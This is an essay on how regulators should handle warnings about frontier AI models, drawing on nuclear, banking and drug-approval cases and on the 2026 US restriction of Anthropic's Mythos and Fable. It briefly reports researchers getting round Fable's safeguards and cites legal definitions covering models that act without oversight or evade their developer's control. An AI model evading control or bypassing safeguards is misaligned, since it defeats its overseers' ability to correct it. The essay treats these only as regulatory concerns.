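In a model from *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), paying private regulators for each unsafe system they find fails to keep them alert. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, regulators that invest catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, and the rest never catch any. Companies see which kind of regulator they have and then decide whether to take precautions. Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of disaster. The simulation has 50 regulators and 50 companies, and members of each group tend to copy whoever is doing best.

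Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1 unit more than poor ones, and the government pays the regulator 1.2 units per company, but only when it catches that company taking risks. Companies behave well under a regulator with good tests, so that regulator catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while one with poor tests breaks even. Regulators learn not to invest in good tests, and companies go back to taking risks.

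Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The regulator with good tests then earns 0.2 units (1.2 − 1), while the careless one earns nothing. In the simulation, many regulators then invest and many companies become safe, but some regulators grow complacent after a quiet period and the risky behaviour returns.

The FRONTIER Act creates a similar incentive. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This could lead to very long reports, since a verifier protects itself by listing every weakness it can think of.

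Private regulators also do better than direct government regulation in the model, but this result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. A government regulator with equally good tests deters more of the dangerous behaviour. It does worse overall because it keeps punishing companies even where the risks are small enough that society would prefer speed, while private regulators stop investing in those cases. A real agency could change its priorities. The private regulators' advantage also matters less if a disaster would mostly hurt people outside the industry, which is the usual reason for regulating frontier AI.

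Government also has to find out which unsafe companies the regulators missed before it can take any money back. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that private regulators need a vigilant public one. Their simulation assigns companies to regulators, so it can't show what happens when companies choose their own regulator.

### Harder to capture, or easier to shop around

Hadfield and Clark think that several private regulators could make government's job easier. Officials would get information from more than one source, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a competitor that cheated. Government could watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies.

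That last advantage disappears for frontier AI, where there are about as many developers as there would be regulators. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that a competitive market could survive with only two or three companies to regulate. Competition also makes scrutiny easier to escape, because a developer only has to find the most lenient auditor instead of winning over a single public agency in full view of its rivals and the press.

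Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark add that the agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. The June draft would have put verifiers under government oversight, but it would also have protected them from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

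The best evidence on lenient auditors comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

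The experiment changed several things at once, and a smoke measurement is much easier to repeat than a search for a model's hidden abilities. But it removed the same incentive that regulatory markets and the American bill would create by letting developers hire their own auditors. Government could still use private auditors but assign them itself, with developers paying into a shared fund. This would reduce price competition among auditors, which matters little to companies of this size. Government staff would still have to repeat a sample of the tests. For the most critical risks, they should also take part in the original tests, as Stein and colleagues recommended in their study of nine industries.

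## How regulators decide, and how warnings get lost

A test result that reveals a dangerous flaw has no effect until it reaches an official who can act on it. The specialist who notices the flaw usually can't order a company to do anything, and the official who can hasn't seen it firsthand, so the warning has to pass through managers, lawyers and sometimes politicians. Any of them can stop it or weaken it without meaning to.

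A regulator's decision depends heavily on whether the company has to show that its product is safe or the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. It also matters who may overrule a specialist, whether that person must explain why, and whether anyone records the disagreement.

The number of officials who must agree before a warning goes forward strongly affects how many justified warnings get lost. Suppose a warning goes to five officials, each of whom would back a justified warning 80% of the time and a false alarm 20% of the time. If all five must agree, false alarms almost never get through (0.2⁵, or about 0.03%), but only 33% of justified warnings do (0.8⁵). If three of the five are enough, 94% of justified warnings get through, along with 6% of false alarms. This example assumes that the officials judge independently, but in practice they listen to one another, so one senior sceptic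 who speaks early may decide the outcome.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

In 2001, after cracks were found at one plant in tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or justify not doing so. Inspection meant shutting down. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency shelved it and agreed with the company on a mid-February shutdown. On 7 March, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through the six-inch steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

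The NRC had first missed the warning years earlier, at the plant. Its inspectors there knew about acid deposits on the lid and in the air monitors, and during a refuelling stop in 2000 one of them saw a picture of the rust. They didn't realise what the deposits could mean, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Officials told GAO that even a full report would have led to action only if somebody had judged the signs a significant safety concern.

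The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so its staff used the guidance for changes to a plant's licence. They initially decided that Davis-Besse did not meet several of the safety factors in that guidance. GAO could not tell whether the plant met them later, because the NRC didn't explain its decision for more than a year. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, but it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

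The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR. The inspector general also thought that the NRC had informally come to demand absolute proof of a problem before it would close a plant. That standard put the burden of proof on the staff, when the company was supposed to justify waiting. The commissioners rejected most of this. Meserve (2003), writing for all of them as chairman, accepted part of one finding and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". If the staff had written down their reasons at the time, the commissioners could have offered that record as evidence instead of only a rebuttal.

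The campaign group NIRS argues that the hole vindicated the staff whom the NRC overruled. The staff were right to want an early inspection, but they were worried about cracks, and nobody had told them about a hole. The compromise kept the reactor running about six and a half weeks longer than the draft order would have, while the corrosion had probably gone on for several years. The inspectors' failure to spot signs of corrosion therefore delayed the discovery much more than the compromise did. FirstEnergy admitted in 2006, when it agreed to pay $28 million, that it had also misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. GAO advised the NRC to write guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC disagreed.

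### Fear of being wrong at the New York Federal Reserve

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had done so badly. Beim's team felt free to be blunt because the report was meant to stay internal, according to Common Dreams (2014). Their 2009 report described examiners who were afraid to make a mistake or contradict their superiors. Managers decided by consensus, and successive rounds of vetting watered down the findings. Muckraker Farm's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a repost of a ProPublica investigation, quotes Beim's conclusion that the culture was "too risk-averse to respond quickly and flexibly to new challenges". Officials' fear of being wrong in front of colleagues left the banks free to take larger risks.

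The report relied on employee interviews, so it can't show how often a finding was lost this way. A later dispute shows how it can happen. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, concluded in 2012 that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss pressed her to change her mind in conversations she secretly recorded. Segarra offered to go through the evidence with more senior officials and accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings, but Muckraker Farm reports that this wasn't enough. The New York Fed dismissed her that year, citing her performance. Her offer was sensible because a manager who overrules a submitted finding leaves a record that wouldn't exist if the manager had persuaded the examiner to withdraw it.

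### Silicon Valley Bank, 2020 to 2023

The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of Silicon Valley Bank shows the same need for consensus. The bank had invested customers' deposits in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion in one day. By then, supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but were still preparing to act.

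| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Found weak management of interest-rate risk in three yearly examinations, but at first gave only advice |
| July 2021 | Rated the bank satisfactory |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on its ability to meet withdrawals; considered a lower rating for governance |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on governance and risk management |
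| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's ratings for the first time since 2017 |
| November 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had spent more than seven months on an enforcement agreement that the bank never received |

The nine-month delay between considering a lower rating and giving one was partly deliberate. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company), staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington waived the 2021 rating so that the team could assemble enough support for a downgrade. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change ratings itself, but in practice it sought the Board staff's agreement. Some San Francisco staff also wondered whether it was reasonable to lower a rating they had just given.

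Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to meet a higher burden of proof, although the reviewers found no formal policy that required it. In 2021 supervisors told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped it without being overruled because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review and also the most nebulous. Michael Barr, who led the review, partly blamed policies introduced under his predecessor, and the reviewers admitted that the effect of those policies on the bank was hard to judge.

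*JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), presented to Congress, offers a rival explanation. It argues that supervisors had plenty of tools but had drifted into something like management consulting and needed to focus on the core risks to a bank's finances. The bank's 31 open findings support this, since 13 concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Escalating all 31 faster would have fixed the bank's password controls sooner but would not necessarily have saved the bank. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it pursued every missing document before investigating a troubling test result.

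### Recording dissent

The NRC has two formal procedures for staff who disagree. An employee who would normally sign off on a document can decline and attach their reasons, which managers must answer in writing. An employee can also file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already taken. A panel from outside the employee's chain of command, usually including one member the employee proposed, then reviews the opinion. A senior manager decides based on the panel's report, and the employee can appeal.

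Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant was violating its licence because newly studied earthquake faults could shake it harder than the licence allowed for. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014, and again on appeal, while the plant kept running. The procedure took more than a year, but it required the agency to answer his argument, and the NRC then published the file.

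The US Food and Drug Administration handled a dispute similarly in 2016. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, although the agency's reviewers thought the evidence was too weak. Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, appealed. The commissioner let Woodcock's decision stand, and the agency published both sides' arguments when it approved the drug, so anyone can read why she overruled the reviewers.

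Many people with doubts never use a formal procedure. The Federal Reserve OIG (2016), the central bank's internal watchdog, examined why employees who supervise large banks kept their views to themselves. Some feared that their performance reviews would suffer, some believed that nothing would happen, and some thought they had to be completely confident before speaking. Such fears have some basis. In a 2018 NRC study of people who had used its formal procedures, some said that doing so had hurt their appraisals or careers. In 2016, seven of the NRC's electrical engineers bypassed the internal channels and petitioned the agency as private citizens about a flaw in reactors' power supplies.

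Dissent procedures therefore work best for a confident specialist who already knows that managers disagree. They would not have helped at Davis-Besse in 2000, because the inspector had a picture of some rust but no opinion to defend. A routine for inspectors to show odd observations to specialists, without having to interpret them first, might have helped. The Federal Reserve OIG found that some managers were already good at getting staff to speak up but had no forum for sharing their methods.

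AI regulators will find it hard to copy the NRC's panels, because in a unit of 38 people everybody works with everybody else. The AI Office could ask members of its Scientific Panel to review a disagreement. DIGIT could use specialists from elsewhere in its department, though few of them will know much about AI models.

### Deadlines and the enforcement pyramid

When officials can't agree about a problem, an escalation deadline moves it up to a more senior official or a stronger measure unless somebody gives a written reason to wait. Without a deadline, the problem stays where it is. If an unresolved governance finding had gone to the Federal Reserve Board automatically after six months, supervisors at the San Francisco Fed wouldn't have needed to build a consensus before raising it.

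Since 1991, US law has required regulators to impose stricter limits as a bank's capital falls past set levels, and normally to close the bank within 90 days once its capital is almost gone. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered these rules, because its official capital figures left out most of the losses on its securities. AI regulators have no equivalent of capital to measure, so their deadlines would have to start from events, such as a failed safety test or an unanswered question. Deadlines also give officials a reason not to issue a finding, since the deadline starts when they issue it. A regulator that adopts deadlines should therefore check for concerns that its staff raised only informally, which is how San Francisco Fed supervisors raised interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank.

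In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an order for enforcement measures, which they pictured as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator does most of its work by persuading companies to comply. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones. Near the top it suspends the company's licence, and at the top it revokes the licence and shuts the company down. When the company co-operates, the regulator returns to milder measures.

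The argument for starting with persuasion, at the base of the pyramid, is that most companies will fix most problems if asked, and that punishing a willing company teaches it to hide things. Persuasion works better when the company knows that the regulator can and will go further, so the measures in the middle of the pyramid are important too. A regulator that can only write letters or close the company will mostly write letters, because closure is too drastic for ordinary faults and everyone knows it.

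Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors stayed near the base of the pyramid for too long, issuing 54 findings from 2019 onwards and never completing the next step. The pyramid also suits repeated, repairable faults better than sudden catastrophes. A regulator can try persuasion first on a factory that leaks a little each month, but if a model might help someone start an epidemic, the regulator may not get a second chance. For such risks it makes sense to start higher, with an order that pauses the release, and move down as the developer supplies evidence.

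### How Washington restricted Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, a warning about an AI model's safeguards went almost directly to senior US officials. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on a call with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the call was about something else and the warning came up almost by accident. But a source in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retells a Politico report, says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

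The next day Bessent met with the White House chief of staff and other senior officials to discuss the model. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on three calls that officials had misunderstood the problem. Officials say they spent hours begging the company to co-operate. A person familiar with Anthropic's position says the company got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

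The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also noted that the US government, UK AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a broad way around them.

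CAISSI had tested the model, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But no rule required anyone to ask for the centre's evidence, and its tests seem to have counted for little. Transformer describes the centre as peripheral to the decision and attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among officials, business leaders and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic took place the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

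Zvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Katie Moussouris, a security executive and apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, said its contents should never have triggered export controls. Zvi agreed with her but still thought the White House needed the power to take a model offline in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable when asked. The security agency's reported view conflicts with Moussouris's. Outsiders can't determine which view is right without the agency's reasoning, just as GAO couldn't judge the Davis-Besse decision.

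The two decisions had opposite outcomes, but in both the regulator lacked a procedure for the situation and used one meant for something else. The NRC used guidance for licence changes because it had none for shutdowns, and the Commerce Department used export controls because it had no procedure for withdrawing a dangerous model. Export controls were a poor fit because a rule about foreigners disabled the models for Americans too, including the companies that were using Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software.

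The best thing about the decision was its speed. A warning from a company's researchers reached the cabinet and became an order within days, while San Francisco's supervisors spent nine months on a rating. But the warning moved that quickly because a chief executive had access to the White House. A CAISSI tester with the same finding would have had to persuade several layers of managers first. Government could reduce the risk of error without losing speed by making emergency orders expire after, say, ten days unless CAISSI has reviewed the evidence and the official in charge has answered its findings in writing.

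The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. These promises about later conduct don't explain why the models were unsafe on 12 June but safe on 30 June. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had spent two weeks working to "analyze and approve" Fable.

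On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to, and would start with a small group of vetted partners. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". June's presidential order on early access was voluntary and did not oblige OpenAI to accept this. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks, which must have made the request more persuasive, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect.

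Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked the government picking the customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Testers can determine what a model can do, but choosing its customers requires judging each company, and the government had published no criteria for that. Transformer found that CAISI was peripheral in this case too, both when officials delayed the model and when they approved it.

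### Dialogue or early enforcement in Brussels

The AI Office has more of the pyramid's middle steps than Washington does. Between informal talks and a ban, it can use requests, tests, orders and fines. The AI Act also lets the Office hold a structured dialogue with a developer before ordering changes. The developer can offer commitments during the dialogue, which the Commission then makes legally binding. This step is useful because breaking a commitment becomes an offence in itself.

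The office has good reasons to prefer dialogue. Engineers may speak more freely in conversation, and a small unit can't run many cases at once. A company can also challenge a formal decision in court, and losing its first case would damage the office for years. Most of the large developers have signed the code of practice, so it makes sense to start by assuming they will co-operate.

Just before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Vice-President Henna Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reports. They argued that the regime would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said they wanted to make the point before the first decisions rather than as criticism afterwards. She also warned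 against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible accident had happened yet. The office also faced pressure in the other direction, since President Trump had just threatened the EU over a fine for Google under a different law.

The critics are right that open-ended dialogue failed at Silicon Valley Bank, but preventing it doesn't require a quick fine. The office sent its first formal requests quickly but was slow to analyse the answers. It could tell each developer at the start how long a dialogue will last and what the office will do if questions remain. If it published the timetable, outsiders could see whether a case was progressing, and an official who wanted to escalate would only have to cite the deadline.

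The office also needs warnings from people outside the developers. In November 2026 the Commission was preparing procedures for enforcing the Act against AI systems, rather than the models they are built on. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft's safeguards for access to the case file but asks for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. Businesses that build on a developer's model are well placed to notice the model's faults, as Amazon was with Fable, but smaller ones may be unable to risk the developer finding out that they complained.

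## How cautious a regulator should be

An official deciding how to respond to a warning can make two kinds of mistake: allowing a model that turns out to be dangerous, or blocking or delaying one that was safe. Demanding more evidence of safety makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Better tests can reduce both, but they take time, so a regulator has to decide how much delay they are worth.

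### When testing is worth the delay

Suppose a developer is ready to release a model and the regulator could hold it back for 60 days of testing. The delay is worth it when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, d is the chance that testing leads to someone finding and fixing it, L is the loss the fault would otherwise cause, and c is the cost of the delay.

For illustration, let L be $100 billion, d be 50% and c be $200 million. Dario Amodei has warned of larger losses, writing in September 2026 that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. With these values, the two sides are equal when p is 0.4%, or one chance in 250. A regulator whose best guess for p is 1% should order the tests, but if that guess is ten times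 too high, ordering them would be a mistake.

| Chance of a serious fault (p) | Expected loss that testing prevents | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $200 million | Release |
| 1% | $500 million | $200 million | Test |
| 10% | $5 billion | $200 million | Test |

Estimates of p for a frontier model can easily differ by a factor of ten, so officials who agree on everything else may still disagree about the delay. The decision should depend on the average of the possible values, which the high ones dominate. If the three values in the table are equally likely, the average is 3.7% and testing prevents an expected loss of $1.85 billion. Even a 5% chance that p is as high as 10% would justify the delay on its own. Uncertainty is therefore usually a reason to test. But uncertainty also gives a lot of influence to whoever proposes the most alarming figure,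 so an agency should make people defend high estimates as carefully as low ones.

A short preliminary test can save more than it costs. Suppose that ten days of testing, at a cost of $33 million, would reveal which of the three values is right. One time in three, the regulator would then skip a full test that costs $150 million more than it saves, for an average gain of $50 million before subtracting the cost of the preliminary test.

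Caution does not make up for a lack of testing capacity. If the testers are so few or inexperienced that d is only 5%, then even with p at 1%, the delay prevents $50 million of expected losses but costs $200 million. An agency in that position should improve its testing before it asks for more time.

Developers will tend to overstate c by quoting their lost sales. If customers use a rival's model for two months instead, the public loses much less than the developer does. But delay can also reduce safety. When the US government's order took Mythos offline in June 2026, companies that had been using it to repair their own software had to stop.

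L depends on what the regulator can still do after release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so the same fault justifies more testing before release.

### What drug approval shows about caution

Economists and political scientists have studied these two errors most closely at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe.

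In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the 1962 drug law. Using the size of the drug market, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1963 to 1970 without the law. They actually introduced 16 a year. Peltzman estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs, even after counting the money they saved by not buying drugs that didn't work. His estimate is probably too high, because the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, although the decline there was smaller.

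Nobody can name the patients who would have taken the drugs that regulation kept off the market, and this affects how officials behave. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising it for approving one were too frequent to count.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives a fuller explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The FDA's influence over companies rests on its reputation for protecting patients, and approving a harmful drug does damage to that reputation that is hard to repair. Waiting lets the agency learn more before it decides, but delay also harms the agency once the people who want the drug are organised. In a 2002 study of drug reviews, Carpenter found that the FDA moved faster when a disease had a wealthy patient organisation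 or a lot of press coverage. AIDS patients knew exactly how delay was harming them, and their protests in the late 1980s helped speed up reviews.

Industry and politicians also push for speed. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. The FDA's own staff disputed an earlier version of this analysis. If the analysis is right, the NRC may face a similar risk, because its new mission and deadlines also press it to decide faster.

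AI regulators probably face a different balance of blame from drug regulators. The people who miss out on a delayed drug mostly never hear of it, while an AI developer and its customers complain immediately when a model is delayed. No AI regulator has yet taken the blame for a catastrophe. These agencies are therefore likely to begin too lenient and become too strict after the first disaster. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose analysis Noahpinion published, similarly fears that if AI progress became visibly dangerous, public pressure could lead politicians to pass badly designed or even draconian rules. It cites the recently proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

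An agency can protect itself from both kinds of pressure by deciding in advance how much evidence it will require. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated how strict drug trials should be for different diseases. It used data on the death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting one that works. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best standard allowed a 24–28% chance, because a dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal if an effective one never arrives. For prostate cancer, the best standard allowed only 1.2–1.5%.

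An AI regulator could vary its standard in the same way, asking for stronger evidence about a model's skill in biology than about its tendency to give bad tax advice. The comparison is limited, though, because the FDA can estimate how often drugs fail from decades of trials, and AI regulators have no similar record. A cancer patient also bears the risk of a new drug but may benefit from it, and can refuse it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be people who had never used the model. This justifies more caution than the average figures alone would.

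### Which risks the law counts

Most AI laws don't ask officials to weigh harms in this way. They define which risks count, and New York does it with numbers. Mondaq explains that the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model also has to contribute materially, in one of three ways:

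- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault or theft if a person did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A high threshold spares a small office thousands of minor complaints. It also focuses the office on harms that lawsuits can't put right, since a company can compensate ten victims but not the victims of an epidemic. But because the threshold applies to a "single incident", it can miss harm spread across many. Ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people would kill 400, yet none would meet the threshold. If a model helped criminals steal $500 from each of ten million people, the total would be $5 billion, and lawyers would argue over whether this was one incident or ten million.

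The threshold also ignores how likely the harm is, beyond requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A one-in-ten chance of 40 deaths is worse on average than a one-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths (four expected deaths against one), but only the second can qualify. A government may reasonably give one large disaster more weight than several small ones, since it can overwhelm hospitals and emergency services, but that doesn't justify giving the small ones no weight.

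The law's exclusions cause difficulties too. One covers information that is already public, but it is unclear whether it applies to a model that collects scattered facts from a hundred journal articles and turns them into a workable recipe for a weapon.

The EU lists kinds of risk instead of numbers. According to The Next Web, the Commission's guidance names four: AI-enabled biological attacks, loss of control, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation. The European Commission also mentions threats to fundamental rights. This list can cover harm that builds up slowly, such as a model nudging millions of users towards false beliefs, which New York's definition would almost certainly miss. But officials have to judge how much manipulation is serious, and a developer can contest their judgement.

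Legislators also have to decide which models a law covers, and most laws use a training compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that such a threshold may soon be out of date and that an agency would struggle to keep it current. A model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, and training compute measures neither. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, regardless of the characteristics of any particular model. This approach suits a regulator that wants to supervise companies continuously, but it could miss a small company that builds something dangerous on top of another developer's model.

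### Where the AI Office should concentrate

The EU's broad list makes the AI Office's choice between two approaches starker. Chloé Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the most capable developers, while Laura Lázaro Cabrera wants enforcement to cover the full range of risks. Touzet sees the Hugging Face break-in as a warning about two of the Commission's four risks, hacking and loss of control. "We got lucky this time", she told The Next Web.

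Both sides think a regulator shouldn't base its priorities on headlines. They mainly disagree about how much attention it should give to harms such as manipulation and discrimination, which are smaller in any one case but much more likely.

The testing rule can't settle which risk a regulator should test for first, because the answer depends on the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, which nobody knows. If there is an even chance that a model manipulates users on a scale that does $1 billion of harm, and testing would catch this one time in five, testing for manipulation is worth $100 million. With the figures used earlier, testing for a catastrophic cyberattack is worth $500 million if the chance of one is 1%, but only $50 million if it is 0.1%.

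Two practical considerations favour Touzet. Europe already has data-protection authorities, equality bodies and rules for large online platforms that deal, imperfectly, with many harms to individual rights, but hardly any other European body can test whether a model helps with a biological attack. Many catastrophic harms would also be irreversible. Lázaro Cabrera's point still matters, because the first specialist in a neglected area will usually find more than the twentieth in a crowded one. The office could concentrate on a handful of developers and still have at least two or three people working on each kind of risk.

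### The proposed waiting period

The biggest current argument about caution concerns AI models that help to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law. According to the summary in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), they include tests that can block releases and internal training, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.

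*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes another of the principles, a waiting period. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to give people time to study each model before developers use it to help design the next one.

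Under the testing rule, this wait is a better trade-off than an equally long delay before release. Customers would lose little, because the developer could still sell the model, subject to any other tests. The wait could also prevent a very large loss, because a fault in a model that designs its successors might spread to all of them.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This is some evidence that developers can use extra time well, though the count doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

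Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the plan is far too weak. If the point of no return is six model generations away, waiting 14 days per generation adds 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. But Häggström's calculation assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the law would gain less time and have smaller drawbacks. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

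Other critics expect such rules to do more harm than good. David Sacks attacked an earlier plan to test and approve models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his argument that the FDA and the FAA take years to approve new products and that China would win if AI developers had to wait too. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather rely on product liability. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without officials having to guess p, but it works badly for the largest disasters, which no company could pay for. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and wouldn't let a company escape a lawsuit by showing that it had followed the rules.

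A fixed waiting period avoids the worst of the queue, but the agency's power to extend it could bring the queue back. A more serious problem is that the wait could shrink America's lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months. If one 90-day wait slowed American developers by the full 90 days, it would use up half of a six-month lead. This is why he also wants tighter controls on chip exports and an agreement with China.

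The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei discusses making AI trustworthy at length but says nothing about the officials who would hold the off switch. Le Pogam also makes the common charge that such rules favour large companies. His main point is a good argument for the recorded reasons and rights of appeal that Washington lacked in June.

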